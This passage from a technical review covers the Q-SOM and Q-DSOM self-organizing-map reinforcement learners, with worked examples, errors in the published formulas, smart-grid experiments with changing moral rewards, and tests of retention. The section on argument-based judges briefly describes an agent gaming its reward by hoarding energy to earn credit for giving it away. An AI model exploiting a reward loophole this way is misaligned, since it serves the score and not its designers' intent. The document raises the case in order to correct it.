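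h(i, u, D) = exp(−(1/η²) × d(i, u)² / ‖D − W_u‖²)

where ‖D − W_i‖ is the distance between the data point and unit i's vector. This distance now appears twice in the update, so a unit half as far from the data point moves only a quarter as much.

The neighbourhood function h also depends on how well the closest unit already matches the data point. The constant η, called the *elasticity*, controls how strongly the units pull on each other. When η = 1 and the closest unit is 1 away from the data point, a unit one grid step from the closest one has an h of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and moves noticeably. If the closest unit is only 0.1 away, h is e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the neighbour effectively stays still. Raising η to 10 brings h back to 0.37 at that distance. Higher elasticity therefore keeps the units closer together.

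A dynamic map changes little when the data are familiar and a lot when they aren't. It also doesn't concentrate its units in the regions the agent visits most. Calba and colleagues argue that this suits reinforcement learning, because the states that decide success are often rare. They compared the two kinds of map on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. An untrained car spends most of its time at the bottom, and an ordinary map tends to put too many units there. Both maps led to near-optimal driving, in about 130 steps, but the dynamic map spread its units better and seemed to learn faster. In early experiments on Acrobot, another standard test, the ordinary map had a slight advantage. They call the work preliminary, and the reward function did not change in either test.

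### Choosing an action

A simple agent driving a car shows how the parts of Q-SOM work together. It observes only the distance to the next speed bump, from 0 (at the bump) to 1 (far away), and controls only the braking force, from 0 to 1. The state map has three units in a row, storing 0.1 (near), 0.5 (middle) and 0.9 (far). The action map has two units, storing 0.2 (gentle) and 0.8 (hard). These numbers are invented, but the learning rates, discount factor and temperature below are the ones Chaput and colleagues chose for Q-SOM.

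The car observes a distance of 0.6. The closest state unit is the middle one, so the car looks up the middle row of its Q-table, which gives 0.9 for gentle braking and 0.5 for hard braking.

To keep exploring, it draws an action at random, with higher Q-values more likely to win. The *Boltzmann distribution* sets the probability of action j in state s as

P(j) = exp(Q(s, j) / τ) / Σ_k exp(Q(s, k) / τ)

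where the sum runs over all the actions. The *temperature* τ controls how much the Q-values matter. A low temperature makes the agent pick the best action almost every time, and a high one makes its choice nearly random. At τ = 0.4, the car brakes gently with probability 0.73 and hard with probability 0.27.

Suppose the draw selects gentle braking, which the action map stores as 0.2. The car adds random noise, say 0.05, and brakes with a force of 0.25. Without this noise, it could try only two braking forces. Smith drew the noise evenly from a fixed range, but Chaput and colleagues use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so most changes are small and a few are large. The large changes can help the agent escape an action that is better than everything close to it but not the best overall.

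### Learning from the result

The car receives a reward of 0.5 and now observes a distance of 0.2. The closest state unit is the near one, where the best available Q-value is 0.6 (for hard braking). With a discount factor of 0.9, this experience suggests that the action was worth

r + γ × max Q(s′, j′) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04

Learning then has three parts. The algorithm first decides whether to keep the noise, since a random change could easily have made things worse. It moves the action map only if the new figure is higher than the Q-value stored for the chosen action. Here 1.04 is higher than 0.9, so the gentle unit moves towards the force the car actually used. With a learning rate of 0.2, it goes from 0.2 to 0.21. The hard unit also moves, because it is a neighbour. If the neighbourhood factor is 0.5 for adjacent units, it goes from 0.8 to 0.745.

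Next comes the Q-table. Ordinary Q-learning would correct one entry, but Q-SOM corrects all of them, on the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar values. For state unit i and action unit m, the update is

new Q(i, m) = Q(i, m) + α × ψ_U(i) × ψ_W(m) × [r + γ × max Q(s′, j′) − Q(i, m)]

The factors ψ_U and ψ_W come from the neighbourhoods of the state map and the action map. Both equal 1 for the units the car just used, and the toy agent again uses 0.5 for adjacent units. With α = 0.6, every entry moves some of the way towards 1.04:

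| State unit | Action unit | Old Q-value | Share of the gap closed | New Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | Gentle | 0.40 | 30% | 0.59 |
| Near | Hard | 0.60 | 15% | 0.67 |
| Middle | Gentle | 0.90 | 60% | 0.98 |
| Middle | Hard | 0.50 | 30% | 0.66 |
| Far | Gentle | 0.70 | 30% | 0.80 |
| Far | Hard | 0.30 | 15% | 0.41 |

Finally, the algorithm moves the state map towards the distance of 0.6 that the car observed before it acted. With a learning rate of 0.5, the middle unit goes from 0.5 to 0.55, the near unit from 0.1 to 0.225, and the far unit from 0.9 to 0.825. This update needs no test because the distance was observed, not guessed like an action.

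Q-DSOM follows the same steps but uses dynamic maps. The observation was only 0.1 from the middle unit, so with a learning rate of 0.8 and an elasticity of 1, Q-DSOM would move that unit by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and would not move its neighbours at all. Its state map is therefore much steadier than Q-SOM's as long as the car stays on familiar roads.

### Settings for a reward that may change at any time

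Most reinforcement learning systems reduce their exploration and learning rates during training so that behaviour settles. Chaput and colleagues kept both constant, because an agent that has settled can't respond when the reward changes. Scheirlinck and Chaput later released a public simulator, *Ethical Smart Grid*, that includes an implementation of Q-SOM. In the code for Q-SOM's map (ethicsai, *Source code for algorithms.qsom.som*), the function that would reduce the learning rate and neighbourhood width returns them unchanged, with a comment that this is "to allow for long-term adaptation".

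A disabled line below it would have halved both values every 1,000 steps, so a learning rate of 0.5 would have fallen below 0.01 after 6,000 steps. If people had changed their minds at that point, the state map could barely have responded.

*Learning behaviours*, a thesis chapter on the same two algorithms, gives the settings that worked best in a simulated energy network:

| Setting | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM |
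| --- | --- | --- |
| State map | 12 × 12 | 12 × 12 |
| State map learning rate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Action map | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 |
| Action map learning rate | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of both maps | none | 1 |
| Q-value learning rate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Action noise | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Temperature | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each agent therefore has 144 state units, nine action units and 1,296 Q-values. The learning rates are high, which is unsurprising because the search favoured agents that adapt fast. It ran each combination of settings ten times on a task whose reward changed twice, and picked the combination with the highest average reward. It did not separately measure how well the agents still did on the earlier objective.

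With a constant temperature, the agent never stops exploring. If one of the nine action units leads the other eight by 0.4 and the temperature is 0.4, the agent chooses it only about a quarter of the time. The amount of exploration also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a new reward function halved the gap between gentle and hard braking from 0.4 to 0.2, the toy car's probability of choosing the better action would drop from 0.73 to 0.62, even at the same temperature.

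### How quickly old values disappear

Since each update keeps a share of 1 − α of the old Q-value, the original number's direct share after k updates is

(1 − α)^k

At Q-SOM's learning rate of 0.6, 40% of an old estimate remains after one update, 16% after two and about 1% after five. At Q-DSOM's rate of 0.8, less than 1% remains after three. At the rate of 0.1 used in the earlier examples, 59% would remain after five. The high rates help the agent adapt, but they also erase almost all of an old estimate within a few visits to a situation.

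Old estimates last longer by an indirect route. The new information in each update includes the value of the next state, which may itself date from before the change. Take a car cruising in a state that always leads back to itself, and suppose each step earns 1 under the old reward and 0.5 under the new one. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value falls from 10 to 5. But the first update aims at 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the estimate only drops from 10 to 9.7. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of

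1 − α × (1 − γ) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94

with each update. After five updates, 73% of the error is still there, and it takes about 75 to bring it down to 1%. With Q-DSOM's settings the factor is 0.96, and it takes about 113.

The leftover from the old reward is an error in the estimate for the new one. It isn't useful retention, because the agent can't isolate it to work out what the old objective would have favoured. It may also have no effect on behaviour. If every action leads to the same next state, the leftover adds the same amount to each action's value, so the ranking of the actions adjusts much faster than the values themselves.

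The slow change does affect the action map, though. The algorithm keeps a noisy action only if it beats the stored Q-value, which still reflects the old reward just after a change. In the cruising example, suppose noise produces a better action that earns 0.6 instead of 0.5. The algorithm rejects it until the stored value has fallen to about 6, which takes around 26 updates. If the reward had instead risen from 0.5 to 1, the algorithm would accept a noisy action that earned only 0.8, worse than the unaltered one, for about the first 15 updates. Designers could reduce both problems by keeping the new reward on roughly the same scale as the old one.

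Updating the estimate for one action also partly overwrites the estimates for others. The published settings for Q-SOM don't include a neighbourhood width, but the default in ethicsai's map code is 1. With that width, a unit next to the chosen one gets a factor of 0.85, and a unit in the opposite corner of the 3 × 3 action map gets 0.28. If the Q-table uses the same factors, one experience with an action in one corner replaces 17% of the estimate for the action in the opposite corner. After five such experiences, only 40% of the original estimate is left, even though the agent hasn't tried that action in the meantime.

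The maps can lose old learning too. A Q-value is useful only if its row and column still represent what they did when the agent learned it. With a learning rate of 0.5, a state unit that is closest to five observations in a row keeps only 3% of its original position. The toy car's action for hard braking moved from 0.8 to 0.745 after a single success with gentle braking. If this continued, the car could lose the ability to brake hard without ever learning that hard braking was a bad idea.

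Old Q-values should last longest in rows for situations the agent no longer meets. If the reward changes in June, the car's estimates for snowy roads should still be intact in December. Because those estimates reflect the old reward, the car would at first drive on snow by the old priorities, but it could build on its existing winter skills. Whether the old values last this way depends on a formula that Chaput and colleagues printed in two different versions.

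### Errors in the published formulas

The update rule in the worked example follows the pseudocode that Chaput and colleagues call Algorithm 2. Their Equation 8 puts the neighbourhood factors in a different place. Applied to every entry in the table, it becomes

new Q(i, m) = α × ψ_U(i) × ψ_W(m) × [r + γ × max Q(s′, j′)] + (1 − α) × Q(i, m)

The published pseudocode and Equation 8 give the same result for the state and action the agent has just used, because both factors are then 1. But Chaput and colleagues write that every Q-value changes at every step, and the two rules give different results for the other entries. In the pseudocode, an entry far from the current state and action has a factor near zero, so it barely changes. Under Equation 8, the same entry receives almost no new information but still loses 60% of its value.

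In the toy car example, the car's experience had a value of 1.04, higher than any value in the table, so there was no reason to lower any of them. But Equation 8 lowers the value of hard braking near the bump from 0.60 to 0.40 and raises the value of gentle braking there from 0.40 to 0.47. An experience further from the bump has therefore switched the car's preference near the bump from hard to gentle braking. Under the pseudocode, the car still prefers hard braking there, by 0.67 to 0.59.

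An entry that stayed outside the neighbourhood for five steps would shrink to 1% of its value, so five steps on a dry road would erase almost everything the car had learned about snow. Under the pseudocode, snow values fade only when the car has experiences close enough to snow on the map.

The pseudocode is probably what Chaput and colleagues intended. It matches Smith's method as described in the University of Edinburgh notes, where each Q-value moves towards the latest result by an amount that depends on its distance from the units in use. It is also hard to see how an agent following Equation 8 could learn a daily routine, since by noon it would have lost most of what it learned about 8 a.m. The public code doesn't clearly settle the question. Its documentation page, ethicsai's *algorithms.qsom.qsom_agent.QsomAgent*, lists updating all Q-values and using the neighbourhoods as defaults,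 but doesn't include the formula. *Learning behaviours* repeats Equation 8. Anyone who needs Q-SOM to retain what it has learned should check the Q-value update in their own copy of the code.

The code does settle a second error, in the rule for choosing actions. Chaput and colleagues print the Boltzmann probability with the temperature outside the exponential:

P(j) = [exp(Q(s, j)) / τ] / Σ_k [exp(Q(s, k)) / τ]

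Every term is now divided by the same τ, so the temperature cancels out. For the toy car's Q-values of 0.9 and 0.5, this formula gives gentle braking a probability of 0.60 at any temperature, while the standard formula gives 0.73 at 0.4 and 0.66 at 0.6. *Learning behaviours* has the same misprint. But ethicsai's *Source code for algorithms.util.action_selector* uses the standard form, dividing each Q-value by the temperature before taking the exponential, even though the comment beside it repeats the misprint. The mistake seems to be only in the write-up. Someone who rebuilt the algorithm from the paper would get an agent that explores more than intended, whatever temperature they set.

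The paper's equation for Q-DSOM's dynamic map leaves out the unit's old vector, so as printed, a unit would jump to a point near zero instead of moving slightly. This is clearly a misprint, because the pseudocode includes the old vector, as do Calba and colleagues.

The equation and the pseudocode also differ, less obviously, in how they treat the neighbourhood. In the equation, neighbours stay still when the closest unit already matches the data. The pseudocode instead uses each unit's own distance from the data, and doesn't square the distances. Suppose the closest unit is 0.1 away from an observation and its neighbour on the grid is 0.5 away from the same observation. With an elasticity of 1, the equation gives the neighbour a factor of practically zero, and the pseudocode gives it e⁻², or 0.14. Under the pseudocode, familiar observations therefore keep moving units that represent other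 situations, and the map loses much of the stability that a dynamic map was chosen to provide. The modules listed in ethicsai's *algorithms.qsom* include only the ordinary map, so they can't be used to determine which version of Q-DSOM produced the published results.

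## What the Q-SOM and Q-DSOM experiments show about adaptation and retention

Chaput and colleagues tested Q-SOM and Q-DSOM on a simulated electricity grid whose reward function changed during the run. The agents coped with the changes better than two standard methods based on neural networks. But the experiments did not measure how well the agents could still meet an old objective on its own, and nobody can work that out from the published scores.

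### A neighbourhood short of energy

The simulator models a group of buildings that share a local hydroelectric plant. A separate learning agent manages each building's energy. The small version has 26 buildings (20 households, 5 offices and a school), and the larger one has 100 (80 households, 19 offices and a school). Each building also produces a little energy, for example from solar panels, and stores it in a battery. There is usually too little local energy for everyone. Buildings can buy more from the national grid, but its sources pollute more.

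At each step, which represents an hour, the agent receives 11 numbers. Eight are the same for every agent. They include the hour, the energy available, and measures of how equal comfort is across buildings and how much energy the buildings are over-consuming. The other three are private: the building's battery level, its comfort at the previous step, and what it has gained or lost by trading. The agent outputs six numbers, which set how much energy it consumes from the local grid, consumes from the battery, stores, gives away, buys and sells.

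A building's comfort depends on how much of its energy need it meets. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023) describes a household and a school that each meet about 80% of their need. The household's comfort is 0.99, but the school's is 0.89 because its comfort curve is stricter. The needs come from public data on hourly energy use in buildings in Anchorage, Alaska. An "annual" version of the simulation follows the seasons, and a simpler "daily" version repeats an average day.

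### Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

With 26 agents acting at once, it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for a good hour. If all of them receive the same reward, a wasteful building benefits from its neighbours' restraint and has little reason to change. If each agent's reward depends only on its own result, it has no reason to leave energy for the others. Chaput and colleagues therefore based most of their rewards on *difference rewards*, which compare the world as it is with the world as it would have been if the agent had not acted:

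D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the current situation, including everyone's actions, and G is the score for the whole neighbourhood.

For equity, G is 1 minus the *Hoover index*, the share of total comfort that would have to move from better-off to worse-off buildings to make all buildings equal. If three buildings had comforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the Hoover index would be 0.19 and equity would be 0.81. Without the third building, the other two would be equal and equity would be 1, so the third agent's reward would be 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. Without the first building, equity would be 0.75, so the first agent's reward would be 0.81 − 0.75 = 0.06. The third agent can improve its reward by raising its own comfort.

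The published formula for over-consumption doesn't quite follow this pattern. Suppose the buildings take 100 units of energy, 20 more than the supply, and one agent takes 10 of the 100. The over-consumed share is 20/100 = 0.2 with that agent and 10/90 = 0.11 without it. A difference reward would be (1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.11) = −0.09. The published formula subtracts both shares from 1, which gives 0.69. If the code uses this formula, the agent's reward also falls when its neighbours over-consume, which is noise that difference rewards are supposed to remove.

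This would also affect how the agent adapts when the reward changes. The over-consumption reward would be about 1 in a good hour, but the equity reward for one building among 26 is usually close to 0. Averaging the two would roughly halve the agent's reward even if it behaved just as well. High Q-values left over from the old reward would then make the agent reject improved actions for a while, as in the earlier cruising car example.

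### Two changing rewards

Chaput and colleagues built two rewards that change on a fixed schedule. The simpler one counts only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps and then switches to the average of over-consumption and equity. The harder one makes the same switch at step 2,000 and brings in comfort at step 6,000:

| Steps | Weight on over-consumption | Weight on equity | Weight on comfort |
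| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 5,999 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| From 6,000 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Nothing tells the agents that a change has happened. They just start to receive different numbers for the same behaviour.

The agents may need to change very little when equity is added at step 2,000. As Chaput and colleagues point out, a building can satisfy the over-consumption reward by consuming nothing. If every building did that, all of them would be equally uncomfortable, which should count as perfect equity. Agents that had already learned to consume nothing would then have no reason to change. Comfort is the first added objective that really conflicts with avoiding over-consumption.

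### The scores

The experiments compared Q-SOM and Q-DSOM with DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. They also included MADDPG, a version for several agents in which the evaluating network sees every agent's data during training. Chaput and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on seven reward functions in four settings (daily or annual, with 26 or 100 buildings). A run's score is the neighbourhood's average reward per step. These are the mean scores for the reward that changes twice:

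| Setting | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily, 26 buildings | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Daily, 100 buildings | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Annual, 26 buildings | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Annual, 100 buildings | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Q-SOM came first in every setting, and its lead over DDPG is too consistent to be chance. In three of the four settings, every Q-SOM run beat every DDPG run, which gives a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0000054, the smallest possible for two groups of ten runs. But a p-value this small does not mean the difference is large. The test gives the same p-value for the equity reward in the settings with 100 buildings, where both algorithms' scores round to 1.00.

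Q-SOM scored significantly higher than the other algorithm in 67 of the 72 published comparisons. It tied with Q-DSOM once and with DDPG four times. All four ties with DDPG came under rewards that never changed, with three settings rewarding over-consumption alone and one using the product of over-consumption and comfort.

Beating MADDPG is weak evidence of adaptation because MADDPG was doing badly before any reward changed. It scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on equity alone, where the other three algorithms scored at least 0.99. DDPG is a more informative comparison, and the table below shows how far Q-SOM was ahead of it under fixed and changing rewards.

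| Reward | Daily, 26 | Daily, 100 | Annual, 26 | Annual, 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-consumption only | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Fixed sum of over-consumption and comfort | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One change | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Two changes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In three settings, Q-SOM and DDPG limited over-consumption about equally well, but Q-SOM scored higher when the reward changed. This is the best evidence in the experiments that Q-SOM adapts well. Adaptation doesn't explain all of the lead, though, because Q-SOM also scored slightly higher on a fixed mixture of objectives. In the annual setting with 26 buildings, DDPG was already far behind on over-consumption alone, so the reward changes may have had little to do with its low score of 0.77 there.

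### Why Q-DSOM did worse than Q-SOM

Q-DSOM scored lower than Q-SOM even though its maps were designed to respond to sudden change. Those maps respond to changes in the data they receive, which here are the agent's observations and actions. A new reward function doesn't change the hour or the size of the energy supply, so most of the adapting has to happen in the Q-table, which both algorithms update by the same rule.

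Q-DSOM also explored more than Q-SOM and added more random noise to its actions. When one of nine actions has an estimated value 0.4 higher than the others, Q-DSOM chooses it about 20% of the time at its temperature of 0.6, and Q-SOM about 25% of the time at 0.4. Exploration that reduces the reward at every step lowers the average score whether or not the reward function changes. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since Q-DSOM trailed Q-SOM by 0.10 to 0.19 on over-consumption alone and by only 0.03 to 0.06 when the reward function changed twice.

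Q-DSOM scored significantly higher than DDPG in all four settings when the reward changed twice, in two of the four when it changed once, and in none when it stayed fixed. So Q-DSOM seems to have some advantage in adapting, but the experiments can't show whether this comes from its dynamic maps, its high learning rates, or its constant exploration. Finding out would require running the same algorithm with learning rates and exploration that decrease over time.

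### What the averages leave out

Q-SOM scored 0.89 in the annual setting with 26 buildings, the same task that Chaput and colleagues used to tune it. The comparison is still valid, because DDPG and MADDPG had the same opportunity and Q-SOM also won in the other three settings. But the designers knew what kind of change was coming, an advantage that someone preparing a car for moral concerns nobody has thought of yet would not have.

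A run's average score can also be high even if the agents never learn the newest objective, comfort. If the runs lasted 10,000 steps, as in the journal article by Chaput and colleagues, over-consumption would account for 53% of the score, equity for 33% and comfort for only 13%. A neighbourhood where no building ever consumed anything would then score 1 before step 6,000 and 2/3 afterwards, provided that equal discomfort counts as perfect equity. Its average would be 0.87, compared with 0.89 for Q-SOM and 0.84 for Q-DSOM.

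The agents were probably doing better than that comparison suggests. When the reward was the product of over-consumption and comfort, a building that consumed nothing would have scored zero, and Q-SOM scored at least 0.81. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must have averaged at least 0.81. Q-SOM agents can evidently learn to serve both objectives when they have both from the start. But an average over the whole run can't show whether they also did so after 6,000 steps without any reward for comfort.

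The average is even less informative about retention. The weight on over-consumption falls from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/3, but the agents still receive feedback about it at every step. An agent could therefore forget everything it knew about over-consumption at step 2,000, relearn it by step 2,500, and lose little on its average. Relearning may be good enough if the designer can keep measuring the old objectives and the agent does no serious harm in the meantime, but it would not help the car with the broken lane sensor.

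The two comparison methods, DDPG and MADDPG, are deep reinforcement learning algorithms that were not built for continual learning and have no special protection against forgetting. Chaput and colleagues tested all the algorithms on this one simulator, and they warn that Q-SOM's success may be partly due to the peculiarities of the grid. They reported no test in which the agents stop learning and are scored on over-consumption alone.

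### Judges that can join or leave

In the experiments described so far, a moral objective is a term in a formula. Chaput (2022) later replaced the formula with software "judges" in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*. Each judge scores every action against one moral value. Designers add a value by switching on another judge, without rewriting the others.

The thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes two kinds of judge and uses four values. Security of supply concerns a building's own comfort, affordability concerns what it pays, inclusiveness concerns equal comfort across the neighbourhood, and environmental sustainability discourages trade with the national grid.

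LAJIMA judges apply logical rules. One rule counts buying up to 100 watts from the national grid as good for sustainability and buying more as bad. Each judge labels the six parts of an action moral, immoral or neutral. Its score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if all six are neutral. In the chapter's simplified example, where an action has only three parts, one judge labels one part moral and two neutral, so it gives a score of 1. Another labels one part moral and two immoral, so it gives 1/3. The agent receives the average, 2/3.

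AJAR judges use graphs of arguments that can attack one another. For example, one argument is that a building did not consume too much. The argument that it consumed more than average attacks this one, and is itself attacked by the argument that the building had been short of energy for several hours. If all three apply, the third defeats the second, so the first survives. The judge then counts the surviving arguments for and against the action. One counting rule starts at 0.5, adds half the fraction of possible favourable arguments that survive, and subtracts half the fraction of possible unfavourable ones that do. If two of four favourable arguments and one of five unfavourable ones survive, the score is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65.

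The graphs make it easier to correct an agent that has found a loophole. Suppose an agent hoards energy in one hour to earn credit for giving it away in the next. Designers can add an argument that applies whenever a building has just hoarded energy, and have it attack the argument that credits the agent for giving. Each value has a separate graph, so designers who add a value don't have to work out how its arguments interact with all the existing ones.

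However, logical rules and arguments can produce coarse rewards. If a judge approves of consumption up to 10% above average, an agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets no extra reward for improving, so it may abandon a promising change. Under one AJAR counting rule, the same action may also earn less later in the run, even though nobody's values have changed, because the rule compares each action with the largest number of arguments that have ever applied at once.

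How the judges' scores are combined also matters. Besides the average, the chapter's experiments tested using only the lowest score, so that an agent couldn't neglect any value. This fails if one judge can never be satisfied. If the sustainability score is stuck at 0.2, the agent's reward stays at 0.2 however much it improves on the other values. The chapter proposes instead picking one judge's score at random, with low scores more likely to be picked. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the agent receives the 0.1 three-quarters of the time.

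### Adding and removing values

The experiments changed the set of active judges on two opposite schedules:

| Steps | Judges added | Judges removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2,000 | Affordability only | All four active |
| From 2,000 | Sustainability joins | Sustainability leaves |
| From 4,000 | Inclusiveness joins | Inclusiveness leaves |
| From 6,000 | Security of supply joins | Security of supply leaves, so only affordability remains |

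With AJAR judges, both algorithms scored above 0.9 on every schedule and with every way of combining the scores. Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM in most of these experiments, and the difference was highly significant. This reversed the earlier result. Neither algorithm had been tuned for the new rewards, so their ranking seems to depend on the reward function. With LAJIMA judges, they performed about equally well in most cases. Agents with only an affordability judge or only a supply judge scored close to 1, but those with only an inclusiveness judge reached about 0.5. Another chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, says the LAJIMA results could have been better and the rules may have been too naive. It describes the whole approach as a proof of concept that is not yet ready for real-world use.

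In the journal article, Chaput and colleagues tracked each value separately over time, using Q-DSOM agents with rule-based judges in 20 runs of 10,000 steps. When all four judges were active from the start, the average reward rose and then fell towards the end, mainly because of inclusiveness. Adding the judges one by one seemed to reduce this problem. The agents still learned sustainability and did slightly better on inclusiveness. The researchers could not tell whether inclusiveness was hard for the algorithm to learn or whether the inclusiveness judge's rules, which outnumbered those of each other judge, were badly calibrated.

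This result is encouraging for designers who want to add values later, since a gradual start did the agents no obvious harm, but it doesn't show that they retained the values they began with. Although its share of the average reward falls from 1 to 1/4, the affordability judge stays active throughout, so the agents can relearn affordability just as they could relearn over-consumption. They also receive only a single number, and *Learning behaviours* acknowledges that they can't tell the moral values apart from it. If affordability scores 1 and a new sustainability judge gives 0.4, the average drops to 0.7. An agent with only the affordability judge would receive the same 0.7 if it had become worse at saving money.

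The schedule that removes judges comes closer to a test of retention. From step 2,000 the agents receive no feedback on sustainability, so anything they still do for it must come from earlier learning or from its overlap with the remaining values. But the score excludes judges that have been removed, and by the end it depends only on affordability, one of the easiest values to learn. It would not fall if the agents abandoned sustainability at step 2,000. Chaput and colleagues considered removal less interesting than addition and focused on addition in their article. The removal runs are more useful for studying forgetting, provided that the removed judges continue to score the agents without affecting their rewards.

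### Other evidence on whether self-organizing maps forget

In a self-organizing map, each observation moves mainly the units near it on the grid. Studies of other systems built on such maps suggest that this doesn't always prevent forgetting, and that how much a map retains depends on what it stores and how it changes.

An ordinary self-organizing map of fixed size can lose old knowledge when data arrive in sequence. In *Neuro-mimetic Task-free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps*, Vaidya, Desell and Ororbia (2024) trained maps on one class of images after another. A standard map drifted as new data came in, while a modified map was nearly twice as accurate on several sets of small images. These maps sorted images without rewards or actions, but Q-SOM's state map has the same weakness if the agent's observations shift for a long time, for example from winter to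 summer.

*Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Online Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Self-Organizing Maps* (Lo and Ghiassian, 2019) uses a dynamic map to protect a neural network from interference. The map identifies the agent's type of situation and turns the network's hidden units up or down accordingly, so learning in one situation mostly changes the units used there. On standard tasks such as Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, this reduced interference without a store of past experience. The result supports the idea that local updates protect knowledge about other situations. However, a new moral objective changes the right action in the same situation, where the map would select the same hidden units as before.

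A system can avoid some of this by keeping its knowledge of the world separate from its goals. The agent in *An Unsupervised Autonomous Learning Framework for Goal-Directed Behaviours in Dynamic Contexts* (Ezenkwu and Starkey, 2022) uses a growing map called TMGWR to learn which actions lead from one situation to another, then plans a route to its current goal. If the goal changes, the agent can plan again with the same map. The original TMGWR still forgot when the task changed, because it recorded each link between situations only as present or absent, so Ezenkwu and Starkey had to introduce a new rule for updating the links.

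Another option is to store what the agent learned for each old task separately. *Self-Organizing Maps for Storage and Transfer of Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal and Bouffanais, 2018) describes a map in which each unit stores a full set of value estimates learned for a task. The agent uses these estimates to guide its exploration when it meets a new task. The map can add units as the agent learns more tasks, so new learning need not overwrite the old. Q-SOM, by contrast, has a single Q-table, where the estimates for a new reward replace those for the old one. However, the agent in the 2018 paper faced separate navigation tasks and did not have to satisfy several objectives with one action.

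### A test that would settle the question

Measuring retention in the smart grid would take little extra work. Each Q-SOM agent is small, so researchers could save a copy of all 26 agents just before step 2,000 and another at the end of the run. They would then switch off learning and random noise in both copies and have every agent take the action with the highest Q-value. They would run both copies through the same simulated year, with the same energy supply, and score over-consumption, equity and comfort separately. They would have to freeze all 26 agents together, because how much energy one building can take without over-consuming depends on its neighbours.

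A fall in the over-consumption score would not by itself prove forgetting, since agents now rewarded for comfort should consume more. Researchers would also need to train new agents on the final three-part reward from the start, for the same total number of steps. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Agents | Training | Frozen score on over-consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
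| Saved before the change | Over-consumption only | 0.88 |
| Fresh | All three objectives from the start | 0.80 |
| Saved at the end | Objectives added in turn | 0.70 |

The fresh agents score 0.08 below the agents trained on over-consumption alone. Because the fresh agents had nothing to forget, this difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the new objectives themselves lower the score. The agents that learned the objectives in turn score another 0.10 lower, and unless they do correspondingly better on equity or comfort, the sequence of changes has made them worse.

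A harder version would drop over-consumption from the reward at step 2,000, so the agents could no longer relearn it. After a few thousand steps on comfort alone, researchers would restore the old reward and count the steps the agents took to return to 0.88. If they needed 300 steps and fresh agents needed 1,500, they must have kept something useful, even if their frozen score was poor. The agents seem unlikely to retain much in situations they meet every day, because Q-SOM overwrites its estimates so quickly.

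Results might differ for rare situations, and the annual simulation is well suited to testing them. If a run starts on 1 January, the reward first changes in late March. By late November, the agents have gone about ten months without a January day, and researchers could then freeze them and test them on January days. If the code uses the update rule in the published pseudocode, the agents could still have a good part of what they learned in January, at least where no other season has produced similar observations. Under Equation 8, which shrinks every estimate outside the current neighbourhood at every step, they would have lost almost all of it. The test would also show which of the two formulas the code uses.

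## Protecting earlier learning in neural network agents

An agent that drives from camera images needs a neural network instead of Q-SOM's small table. Researchers have worked for about a decade on protecting what such networks have learned. They have mostly tested their methods on sequences of different tasks, so it is unclear how well the methods work when only the reward changes.

### How unprotected agents forget

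*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of agent that had to learn four ways of parking a simulated car. PPO learns from the experience its current policy has just collected, then discards it. SAC stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Drama learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and trains a PPO agent inside it. Each agent spent 500,000 steps on perpendicular parking, then the same again on spaces at 25°, spaces at 50° and parallel parking.

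All three agents got worse at perpendicular parking once training moved on to other tasks. PPO and Drama declined drastically after the first switch, while SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. SAC's buffer kept only the most recent million steps, so by then half of the perpendicular parking records had gone. When the researchers mixed the four tasks at random instead, every agent learned them about as well as it had learned each one alone. The networks evidently had enough capacity for all four skills, and training on them in sequence caused the loss.

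Drama's world model did not visibly protect it from forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge may carry over between tasks while the policy trained inside it does not. This fits Nijjer's finding that the part of an agent that chooses actions can lose a skill even when the model still has the knowledge behind it.

A method that preserves an old reward component can also preserve a mistake in it. The researchers had designed their reward for perpendicular parking, and it took account of the car's heading. In a parallel space either direction would do, but a car facing the "wrong" way had to turn through 180° to earn the full reward. PPO succeeded only about 60% of the time, even with twice the training, until they corrected the reward and retuned the algorithm.

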